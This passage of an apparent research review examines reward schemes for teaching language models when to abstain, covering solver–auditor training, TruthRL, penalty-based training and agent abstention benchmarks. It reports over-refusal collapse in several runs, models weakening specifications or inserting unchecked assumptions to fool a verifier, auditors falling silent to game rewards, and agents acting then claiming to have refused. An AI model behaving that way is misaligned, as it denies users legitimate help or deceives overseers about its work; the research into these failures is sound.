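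The fixed-default run failed as the theory predicts. The auditor stopped writing tests as the solver became more competent. By round 46 it declined to flag 99.7% of the time, and the principal value was −0.166. This is unsurprising given the default rewards, which give the auditor 1 for a catch and 0.05 for staying silent on correct code, but subtract 1 for a false positive and 0.15 for a test that misses a bug. Suppose its tests would catch 30% of wrong solutions and wrongly flag 20% of correct ones. Writing a test then has a higher expected reward than silence only while fewer than about 44% of solutions are correct. Malformed tests, which carry a penalty of 2 each, would lower that threshold.

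Once the auditor fell silent, the solver earned 0.1 for every wrong attempt and had nothing to gain by abstaining. This may also explain why it kept attempting tasks, whereas a solver trained alone with the same abstention reward but 0 for wrong answers abstained on almost everything.

The default profile therefore did badly alone, although the controller estimated its value at 0.271 when it was one of eight profiles. The controller made that estimate using a pair of models that other profiles had already shaped, so it could not predict the effect of 80 rounds under the default alone.

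The fixed-binary run ended with a principal value near zero, which the researchers note is the score for always giving an empty response. Always abstaining would score slightly higher, at 0.1. In a separate test with two attempts per task, the final adaptive pair scored 0.213, modestly better than universal refusal.

Most of the improvement came from the solver. When the researchers paired solvers and auditors saved at different points in training, the untrained pair scored −0.053. Replacing only the auditor with its final version raised this to 0.085, while replacing only the solver raised it to 0.176. The final solver scored highest, at 0.286, with an auditor from round 22, so training the auditor further did not steadily help. A smaller auditor, with 3 billion parameters, was also enough for a trained pair to reach 0.17.

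### Fewer errors but a lower score on LiveCodeBench

The researchers also ran the final models on 400 LiveCodeBench tasks. The adaptive solver had a hallucination rate of 0.5675, against 0.84 for fixed binary and 0.8525 for the untrained model. It also had the highest attempted pass rate of the four systems, although it solved slightly fewer tasks than fixed binary. But its principal value was lower than the untrained model's, fixed binary's or solver only's.

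Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low score to the solver abstaining much more often. They regard this as a calibration problem, because the solver learned when to abstain on one mix of tasks and then faced a harder mix. They suggest adjusting the principal values for the new tasks, or letting the controller keep adapting the rewards on those tasks.

When forced to answer, the solver failed nearly all of the LiveCodeBench tasks on which it had abstained. Under the value table, replacing such attempts with abstentions lowers the principal value only if the auditor would have caught about 73% or more of the failures. So if abstaining explains the adaptive pair's low score, the other systems were earning credit for wrong code that their auditors flagged. The other possible explanation is that the adaptive pair's auditor caught a smaller share of errors than the other auditors did.

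A careless auditor can do very well on a benchmark this hard. If the untrained solver got 85% of tasks wrong and the rest right, pairing it with an auditor that flagged everything would give a principal value of about 0.38, compared with 0.1 for abstaining on every task. A principal who cares mainly about avoiding bad code might still prefer the adaptive solver, despite its lower score.

The evidence has other limits. Each method was trained only once, so the confidence intervals cover variation between tasks but not between training runs. The methods were matched on training steps but not on compute, because the two-model methods must also generate and run the auditor's tests. Coding is an unusually easy setting, since hidden tests can settle whether an answer was right.

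Without such tests, nobody can penalize a silent failure. The researchers propose a way around this, but their experiments do not test it. A judge, such as a human expert, reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of those it doesn't. Neither model knows which unflagged answers the judge will check, so the auditor can't rely on silence to hide the solver's errors, and both models can be penalized for an error found this way. If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers, the principal counts each of those reviewed answers 20 times to estimate how common silent failures are. A low review rate means less work for the judge but produces noisy estimates, and the judge can also make mistakes.

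### What counts as a catch

Ranking caught failures above silent ones helps only if a catch is evidence of a real fault. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one model that repairs software and writes a test for its own repair. The reward has no term for abstention. Its largest term rewards a correct repair, and the other terms are small enough that every correct repair outscores every incorrect one.

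A smaller part of the reward concerns the test. The model loses 0.5 if the test accepts a wrong repair (a silent failure) and 0.25 if the test rejects a correct one. By these penalties alone, a test should reject a repair that has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Under Agarwal and colleagues' principal values, flagging an attempt is worthwhile only when it has more than a 46% chance of being wrong, because those values put more relative weight on avoiding false positives.

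The model also earns credit for each known-bad version of the code that its test detects. The researchers produce these versions by making small harmful changes to the repair and keeping the results that fail the benchmark's own tests. The buggy median function would be one example.

The bad version must fail an assertion, a line that compares the program's result with the expected one. A crash earns no reward, because a test that imports a missing file or calls a function incorrectly would crash on good and bad code alike. The paper calls these crashes "uncaught errors", meaning errors that stop the program, not silent failures.

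When the researchers let crashes count as detections, the share of held-out software issues that the model fixed on its first attempt fell from 43.0% to 39.6%. Rewarding only correct repairs had also produced 39.6%, so counting crashes removed the whole gain from rewarding good tests. Among the repairs that the model's tests accepted, the share that were correct fell from 41.7% under the full reward to 33.0%, so most accepted repairs were wrong in both cases.

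The full reward did make the model's tests better at telling correct repairs from wrong ones. On a fixed set of repairs, the tests rejected 87.4% of the wrong ones, up from 73.0% before this stage of training, and accepted 80% of the correct ones, up from 72%. They rejected only 74% of wrong repairs written by other systems. The reward uses the benchmark's tests to decide which versions are bad, so, like the solver–auditor game, it needs a trusted outside check.

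### When failures cannot stay silent

A program verifier is a much stronger check than a single test. It tries to prove that, for every possible input, a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. The programmer usually has to supply the intermediate steps of the proof. When the proof is incomplete, the verifier reports the parts that failed.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs together with their proofs. A model could work with the verifier for up to 20 turns, and its best submission determined the main score:

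| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

Here, submitting nothing scores well below an honest failure, whereas Agarwal and colleagues rank abstention above a silent failure. The two designs are compatible because an honest failure can't be silent when a verifier checks every submission. The verifier catches every failure except those caused by mistakes in the specification itself, and at a 100% catch rate the principal values in the solver–auditor game also favour attempting everything.

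Ma and colleagues penalize missing submissions because a model that has learned that most of its attempts score near zero might otherwise stop submitting. An honest attempt scores at least 0 and a missing submission scores −1.5, so the model does better by trying, however unlikely it is to succeed.

Partial credit serves a related purpose by rewarding near misses more than hopeless attempts. An incomplete proof scores the weighted share of the required proof steps that succeed. The researchers compared this with a reward of 1 for a complete, sound proof and 0 for anything else. On held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of verified programs, their largest model solved 66.1% before training, 71.0% with the right-or-wrong reward and 93.5% with the graded one. The gap was much smaller when the model supplied only the proof, at 75.2% against 76.7%.

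The equivalent of a silent failure here is a program that the verifier accepts for a bad reason. A model asked for a proven median function could weaken the specification so that it requires only that the function return a number, or add a line that makes the verifier assume the result is the median. The verifier would accept either program. A separate audit therefore compares the submitted specification with the original and checks for added assumptions, and its result overrides the verifier's.

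Some kinds of cheating score higher than submitting nothing. An altered specification scores between −1 and 0, although Ma and colleagues describe the −1.5 for submitting nothing as higher than the score for any dishonest attempt. An honest partial proof scores at least as well as tampering or submitting nothing, so a model that can write one gains no reward by tampering.

One logged episode shows both the need for the audit and a gap in the table. The model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy, then closed the proof with an unchecked assumption. The verifier reported that every step had succeeded. The audit caught the assumption, so the model received the penalty instead of the full bonus. But the table has no outcome for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, so a model that explained the problem and submitted no program would have scored −1.5.

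## Penalising wrong answers while abstention earns nothing

The simplest reward table that treats abstaining differently from being wrong gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. It needs only a checker that has the right answer, not an auditor, because it treats caught and silent failures the same.

*Learning When Not to Answer* (2019) describes an early version of this scheme, used in a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. The system follows links until it reaches an entity, which it returns as its answer. Because the graph may not contain the answer, the researchers linked every entity to a special "no answer" entity. They report that if "no answer" earns the same reward as a correct answer, the system learns to choose it every time. They attribute this to unanswerable questions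 having no common pattern for the system to learn. The break-even formula also predicts it, since equal rewards put the threshold at 100%. The researchers therefore made the reward positive for a correct answer, neutral for "no answer" and negative for a wrong one.

### Telling a model what an error costs

Training is expensive, so it would be convenient if developers could just tell a finished model the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tried this on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their prompts, they included the option to respond "I don't know", a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer, and an instruction to maximize expected reward. A control prompt included the same option but no scoring rule.

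On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, abstention stayed near zero and the error rate barely changed as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained under any of the five prompts, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 25, a model with a 6% error rate loses 0.56 points per question on average, so even the most accurate model would have scored better by always abstaining.

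Some models did abstain more under the penalty on GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions under the control prompt and 20.8% at a penalty of 100, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These changes are in the right direction but much too small. At a penalty of 100, answering scores better than abstaining only if accuracy is at least 99%, and no model got more than about 74% of the questions right.

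Models can consider the penalty in their written reasoning and still choose badly between answering and abstaining. On a GSM8K problem about two people's salaries, with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 called the question ambiguous and wrote "I don't know" as the safest response, then gave a number anyway. The benchmark counts that number as wrong, although it follows if both salaries rose by the same percentage. With a penalty of 25, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on a question about kittens that only required adding 7, 21 and 12, citing the risk of misreading it.

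Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this insensitivity to the stated penalty to earlier training with binary rewards, under which abstaining never scores better than guessing. They saw it again in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, after a short stage of such training. The model abstained on 6.6% of medical questions when the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 1, and on 5.9% when it was 5. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not run the same test on a version without that training.

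Newer models may be somewhat more responsive, as GPT-5 was in the 2026 SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, but not enough for answering to score better than abstaining at the higher penalties.

### Higher stakes without a stated penalty

Users rarely state a penalty, but the stakes are often clear from the task. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as managing files or booking travel in a simulated environment. Each of the 263 tasks has two versions that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version. In the other, it should abstain because, for example, two records conflict or a necessary tool is missing. Abstaining here means refusing or asking for clarification, which is broader than saying "I don't know".

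An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should abstain.

The models were not noticeably more careful on tasks that would change something, such as by deleting a file. When abstaining was right, they refused 63.0% of the time on these tasks and 62.0% on tasks that only asked for information. The two sets contain different tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stakes. The pairs built around high-stakes actions isolate that effect better, and the models differed widely on them. Counting only pairs where the model handled the ordinary version correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on 77.5% of the high-stakes versions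 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 10.0%.

In tasks where the problem appeared only after the agent had started using its tools, 74% of failures to abstain came after the agent had seen the evidence. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, but successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining.

These scores also depend on what counts as abstaining. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it avoided the critical action but never told the user. Liu and colleagues treat this as a failure, since the user can't know that the agent stopped or why. Counting these runs as successes would raise the success rate from 59.9% to 77.7%. Some models would gain much more than others, since Kimi K2.5 stopped without telling the user in 37.6% of its runs. However, Liu and colleagues found that giving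 partial credit for such runs barely changed the ranking. In another 19.7% of runs the agent went ahead with the action, and in the remaining 2.6% it did so and then claimed to have refused.

### Training with a penalty of 1

Changing the rewards in training has a much larger effect than stating a penalty. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They used GRPO to train Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, both with and without retrieved documents. They prompted the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, and a language model judged the answers. They also trained comparison models with a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention.

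Under the three-valued reward, training discourages an abstention if correct responses outnumber wrong ones in its group, and encourages it if wrong responses outnumber correct ones.

Wei and colleagues found that, during training, the share of abstentions rose steadily in groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups with an abstention and at least one correct answer. They say groups with a correct answer penalize abstention, but a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers has an average reward of −0.25, so training still favours the abstention. Even so, the opposite trends suggest that the model was learning to abstain on some questions and answer others. Under the binary reward, abstention fell to almost zero overall.

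The table shows average results on four question-answering benchmarks for the settings in which TruthRL left the model most and least willing to answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Attempted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| Llama with documents, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
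| Llama with documents, TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |
| Qwen without documents, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen without documents, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen without documents, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers in both settings. TruthRL produced somewhat fewer, but also far fewer errors, and with documents Llama still answered more questions correctly than before training. For Qwen without documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by nearly four-fifths and correct answers by about a fifth. R-Tuning reached a similar error rate with the same model but reduced correct answers by more than half.

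The difference was even clearer on GSM8K, which was not used in training. The TruthRL model abstained on 2.7% of the maths problems and solved 84.6%, up from 83.0% originally. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%. Teaching it to say "I don't know" to factual questions had made it refuse maths problems that it could previously solve.

Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward while keeping the other two rewards at 1 and −1. They ran these tests on CRAG, using Llama with documents:

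| Abstention reward | Break-even accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstention is best because it gives the highest score for correct answers minus wrong ones. But this score also values an abstention at 0, which favours that reward. If the principal valued an abstention at 0.5, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest, at 51.6 against 49.2.

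### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models with different penalties for wrong answers, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their most controlled experiment used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model reads statements by five, six or seven characters and must work out which are knights and which are knaves. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 of these puzzles, with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

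Without a penalty, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got 84% right. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about a fifth and got about 95% of the rest right. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on about a third and got over 99% of the rest right. Most abstentions were on hard puzzles. At penalties from 1 to 10, the trained models abstained on roughly 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.

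The model with a penalty of 10 came close to universal refusal around step 80 of training, when it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles. By step 300, this had fallen to 10%. Each group contained eight responses, so if the 97% rate applied evenly, about one group in five still included an attempt. Training could therefore still reward correct answers and reduce abstention.

At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything and, according to the paper's main text, did not recover. With each error penalised by 20, the model trained with a penalty of 10 scores 0.559 per puzzle, while a model that always abstains scores 0, so training with the penalty of 20 produced a worse model even by its own reward table. However, an appendix caption contradicts the account of this run by listing 40–70% correct answers for every penalty, including 20, which is impossible for a model that never answers.

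The models in these experiments probably abstained partly for reasons other than doubt about the answer. A response that broke the required format or exceeded 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) was penalised half as much as a wrong answer, and about 90% of the original model's responses to hard puzzles were too long. Saying "I don't know" avoided that penalty. Of the 44 abstentions the researchers examined, 59% cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long", while 23% said the puzzle was too hard.

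The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on difficult competition problems from MATH, and with Qwen3-1.7B on medical multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA.

| Penalty | Break-even accuracy | MATH coverage | MATH attempted pass rate | MedMCQA coverage | MedMCQA attempted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
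| 2 | 66.7% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 65.6% | 95.8% | 0.4% | Not given |

On MATH, a penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 was much less efficient, reducing errors by 2.5 percentage points and correct answers by 19.

The medical model nearly stopped answering at a penalty of 10, but this may have been sensible. At that penalty, a model must get 90.9% of its attempts right to break even, and none of the medical models got more than 87.0% right. A model with 87.0% accuracy would lose about 0.43 points per answer. On the logic puzzles, however, selective answering could still earn a positive reward at a penalty of 20.

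To test whether the models abstained on the right problems, Mohamadi and colleagues checked how often the model trained without a penalty solved the problems the others declined. On the MATH problems that the penalty-1 model mostly declined, the no-penalty model was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall. On those that the penalty-10 model declined, the no-penalty model was right 75.2% of the time. That is still below the 90.9% threshold, so abstaining was right on average, even though about three in four attempts would have succeeded.

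Some abstentions were clearly unnecessary. The model trained without a penalty solved one logic puzzle on every attempt, while the penalty-10 model abstained on it 71.9% of the time. In one published transcript, the penalty-10 model followed the same reasoning as the unpenalized model but abstained one step before the solution.

Asking again recovers many of these lost answers. Querying the penalty-1 model until it answered, up to 64 times per puzzle, raised its share of correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and its share of wrong answers from about 3% to 7%. Starting with the most cautious model and moving to a less cautious one after each abstention solved 88.1% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 queries. Both results beat the 84% from the model trained without a penalty, so the penalties had made the models less willing to answer without destroying their ability to solve the puzzles.

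A single model that adjusted to the stated penalty would be more convenient than a separate model for each one. The researchers tried to train one on MATH by varying the penalty and stating it in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty increased, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better. Training with stated penalties therefore taught the model mostly to be cautious in general, and only slightly to adjust to the stated penalty.

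### What may have kept these models answering

A penalty of 1 did not cause universal refusal in any of these experiments when the checker was reliable. At that penalty, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being correct is above 50%, which leaves many tasks worth attempting. For the two models that stopped answering, the threshold was above 90%. But these are mostly single runs on different tasks, so they don't establish a safe limit.

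Retrieved documents helped because they made more questions answerable. In TruthRL, they raised Qwen's coverage from 31.5% to 52.2% and Llama's from 51.5% to 63.2%. But they were not essential. Before training, Qwen without documents got only 39% of its attempts on CRAG right, so an agent that had to treat every question alike would have abstained on all of them. After training, Qwen without documents still attempted about a third of the questions and got 74% of those right.

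A large base model was not essential either. With documents, TruthRL worked on two models with 3 billion parameters, which abstained on 30% and 46% of CRAG questions. It seems to matter more whether the model has enough tasks on which its accuracy exceeds the threshold. At a penalty of 10, the MATH model kept answering about two-thirds of the problems, while the medical model almost stopped answering. The models trained without a penalty got 88.5% of the MATH problems right but only 50.1% of the medical questions.

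The KL penalty probably contributed little. Its coefficient in TruthRL was 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, and the logic-puzzle runs had no KL penalty.

The checker mattered far more. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule-based checker, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right, even though the penalty was still 1. They attribute this to the language model's better judgement of partly correct answers. If a checker accepts only a share s of correct answers and rejects all wrong ones, answering pays only when

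$$p > \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)\,s}$$

With a penalty of 1 and a checker that accepts every correct answer, a model does better by answering than abstaining when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the checker accepts only 60% of correct answers, that threshold rises to 83%. If it accepts fewer than half, even a model that is always right does better by abstaining.

Such mistakes matter more at higher penalties. On MATH, differences in notation led the checker to reject about 1.3% of the correct answers from the model trained without a penalty. That hardly matters at a penalty of 1, but Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis. At that penalty, with a checker that made mistakes at the same rate, a model that was always right would lose about 0.3 points per answer on average.

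## What happens when abstaining is rewarded

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever accuracy is above 10%. These rewards encourage caution much less than the penalty of 1 for wrong answers in TruthRL, where the models kept answering. But when Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver with these rewards, it stopped answering almost entirely.

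### An abstention reward of 0.1

The solver-only baseline gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for everything else, including an abstention. The run raised the reward for abstaining to 0.1 and kept the other rewards and the number of training steps the same.

The final model abstained on 97.5% of the held-out validation tasks, passed 1.5% and got 1.0% wrong. The baseline got 62.2% wrong. On LiveCodeBench, the variant declined all 400 tasks, including the 142 that the benchmark rates as easy. The researchers kept this run out of their main comparison because it reduced errors only by abstaining.

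The model still answered a few of the validation tasks, and 60% of those answers were right. It had kept some ability to pick out tasks it could do, but with a threshold of 10% it should have attempted many more.

### Was refusing the low-risk choice?

Agarwal and colleagues call the result a "degenerate low-risk policy". Abstaining carries no risk because it always earns 0.1, whereas an attempt earns 1 or 0. But an agent that chose separately for each task would abstain only when its chance of passing was below 10%. Even an agent that had to treat every task alike would attempt them all if it passed more than 10% of them.

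The untrained solver probably did. It gave wrong answers 61.9% of the time on the validation tasks, so it passed at most 38.1%, with any abstentions and cut-off responses making up the rest. The collapsed model earned

$$0.015 \times 1 + 0.975 \times 0.1 = 0.1125$$

per task. Training therefore raised the reward only if the untrained solver passed fewer than about 11% of the tasks. In that case, more than a quarter of its responses must have been abstentions or cut-off answers.

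The fixed-default run, which began from the same model, suggests a much higher pass rate. By round 46, the auditor flagged almost nothing, so the pair's principal value was roughly the share of correct solutions minus the share of wrong ones. That value was −0.166, so the solver passed about 42% of the tasks if it attempted all of them. Its error rate fell only from 61.9% to 59.8% over the run, so its pass rate probably didn't start far below 42%. If the untrained solver passed 30% of the tasks, training with the abstention reward cut its average reward by more than 60%.

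An agent that disliked uncertainty might still take the certain 0.1, but only if the dislike were strong. For example, an agent that valued every reward at its square root would abstain whenever its chance of passing was below 32%. The training objective includes no such dislike, and *Alignment as equilibrium design* (Hazan, 2026) stresses that it does not mean the model consciously weighs rewards.

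"Low-risk" therefore fairly describes the model's final behavior, but it doesn't explain why the model learned it. A likelier explanation is that updates on hard tasks, where abstaining outscored every attempt, made the model abstain on easy tasks too.

The evidence is a single run with no KL penalty. It shows that an abstention reward of 0.1 can lead to universal refusal, but not how often this happens or whether 0.05 would be safe. Agarwal and colleagues report only the final model, so the collapse could have been sudden or gradual. More training might have reversed it, as happened in one of the logic-puzzle runs by Mohamadi and colleagues.

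The collapse seems unlikely to be a fluke, because several other groups have reported it under fixed abstention rewards. It also depends on more than the size of the reward. The adaptive solver spent 11 of its 80 rounds under a profile that rewarded abstaining with 0.55, and it kept answering. Those rounds also penalised caught failures and alternated with rounds under profiles that favoured attempts.

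### How the collapsed model scores

The principal values an abstention at 0.1, so the collapsed model scores exactly 0.1 on LiveCodeBench. On the validation tasks, it would score between 0.10 and 0.12, depending on how many of its few errors an auditor caught and assuming no false positives. That is higher than the scores of the untrained pair, fixed binary and fixed default, which were all near zero or negative, even though the collapsed model solved only 1.5% of the tasks.

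The adaptive pair scored lowest of the four systems in the LiveCodeBench comparison, but whether any of them beat universal refusal depends on the auditor. The next table shows the lowest catch rate at which each system could score more than 0.1. These best-case figures are calculated from the published error rates and assume that there were no false positives and that the untrained and fixed-binary solvers never abstained. The adaptive solver passed fewer tasks than fixed binary, so the table caps its pass rate at 16% and counts the rest of its responses as abstentions.

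| System on LiveCodeBench | Wrong answers | Catch rate needed to beat refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 85.25% | 63% |
| Fixed binary | 84.0% | 62% |
| Adaptive | 56.75% | 56% |

Fixed default, whose auditor caught almost nothing, scored −0.7475 on the same 400 tasks. If its solver attempted nearly all of them, it solved about one in eight, yet the principal's values rank it far below a model that solved none. That ranking is defensible, since a user would get about seven hidden bugs for every working program. But the same code would score about 0.24 with an auditor that caught three-quarters of the errors and flagged nothing else. The score therefore depends on the auditor as well as the solver, except for the collapsed model, which scores 0.1 with any auditor.

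A system that scores below 0.1 is worse, by the principal's own values, than one that abstains on every task. A model that helps with many tasks but makes many errors can score slightly above 0.1, and so can a model that abstains on almost every task. To distinguish them, a reader needs the coverage and the number of tasks solved as well as the principal value.

### Varying the abstention reward

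In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining, keeping 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions with four options each. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and instructed the model to choose it unless certain. The first row shows the models before training, with the fifth option available.

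| Abstention reward | Break-even accuracy | Granite correct | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
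| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumps from 7% to 78% when the abstention reward rises from −0.25 to 0. Before training, it got 48% of its attempts right. That is above the 37.5% threshold for answering at a reward of −0.25 and just below the 50% threshold at 0, so an agent that had to treat every question alike would switch from answering everything to answering nothing between these two rewards. Granite did somewhat better than such an agent. With an abstention reward of 0, it still answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right.

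Before training, 71% of Qwen's attempted answers were correct, which is above every threshold in the table. Qwen abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose, but it never reached universal refusal.

With an abstention reward of 0.3, Granite's reward table favoured something close to universal refusal, and training produced it. The coding solver also refused, but its rewards favoured answering. Under Granite's rewards, the untrained model would earn about −0.02 per question, while refusing everything earns 0.3. The version trained with an abstention reward of 0 would have earned 0.32, hardly more than full refusal.

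Granite lost two-thirds of its correct answers at an abstention reward of 0 and all of them at 0.3. This contradicts Jha and colleagues' conclusion that rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce wrong answers on multiple-choice tests without a severe loss of accuracy. The conclusion is generous even for Qwen, whose wrong and correct answers both fell by 17 percentage points between the first row of the table and a reward of 0.3. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the jump in Granite's abstentions is far too large to be noise.

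### The starting habit matters as much as the reward

Before training, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time on MATH, a set of competition problems. With eight responses per problem, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model never abstained and solved 66% of the problems, up from 46%.

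To get round this, Jha and colleagues first taught the model to abstain by supervised training, in which it imitates example answers. They did this in two ways:

- **Random** replaced 30% of the example answers with "I don't know", whatever the question.
- **R-Tuning**, which Wei and colleagues also tried, replaced only the answers to questions that the original model had got wrong.

They then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. For Granite on MATH, they report a long sweep after R-Tuning:

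| Abstention reward | Break-even accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 2.5% | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% |
| −0.9 | 5% | 24.6% | 68.8% | 6.6% |
| −0.8 | 10% | 32.4% | 60.0% | 7.6% |
| −0.75 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 58.6% | 12.4% |
| −0.7 | 15% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 18.0% |
| −0.6 | 20% | 25.2% | 48.8% | 26.0% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% |
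| −0.1 | 45% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 92.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 98.0% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 98.2% |

(The published figures for −0.7 add up to 104%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

Here the model already abstains on 81% of the problems when the reward for abstaining is −0.25, which is still a penalty. Its average reward is −0.22, barely better than the −0.25 it would get by refusing everything. The version without supervised training had the same rewards and problems, never abstained, and averaged 0.32, so the reward table did not force the refusal. The main difference was how the model already behaved when reinforcement learning began. Jha and colleagues say that "I don't know" made up about 60% of answers after the R-Tuning stage, and that the model could not recover from this.

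On MedMCQA, the same two methods gave Granite quite different results:

| Abstention reward | Random: correct | Random: wrong | Random: abstained | R-Tuning: correct | R-Tuning: wrong | R-Tuning: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 39% | 58% | 3% | 48% | 46% | 4% |
| −0.4 | 31% | 56% | 13% | – | – | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 40% | 21% | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| −0.2 | 28% | 34% | 38% | – | – | – |
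| −0.1 | 20% | 38% | 42% | – | – | – |
| 0 | 13% | 14% | 73% | 47% | 46% | 7% |
| 0.1 | – | – | – | 46% | 49% | 5% |

After random supervised training, the model still abstains more as the reward for abstaining rises, but it is bad at choosing which questions to abstain on. At a reward of 0, it gets 48% of its attempts right, compared with 71% for the version without supervised training. This isn't surprising, since its training examples paired "I don't know" with easy and hard questions alike.

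After R-Tuning, the abstention reward makes almost no difference. Even with a reward of 0.1, where the threshold is 55% and the model gets only 48% of its attempts right, it abstains on 5% of the questions. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that R-Tuning left the model with too many abstentions, and Jha and colleagues don't offer another explanation.

These results show that there is no simple rule for how high a developer can safely set the reward for abstaining. In TruthRL, Llama with documents still answered two-thirds of the questions at an abstention reward of 0.5, with the same rewards of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. But Granite refused nearly all the MATH problems at a lower abstention reward of −0.1.

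### When abstaining earns as much as being right

The most extreme case is a table that rewards abstention as much as a correct answer. The confidence threshold for answering is then 100%, and the early knowledge-graph system learned to choose "no answer" every time under such rewards. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of this kind and did not get universal refusal.

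Their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, works as follows:

1. The model responds to a prompt.
2. A search over stored web pages picks out the passages most relevant to the response.
3. A second model, Qwen3-32B, reads the response and the passages together and looks for contradictions.
4. The response earns 1 if there are none and 0 if there is at least one.

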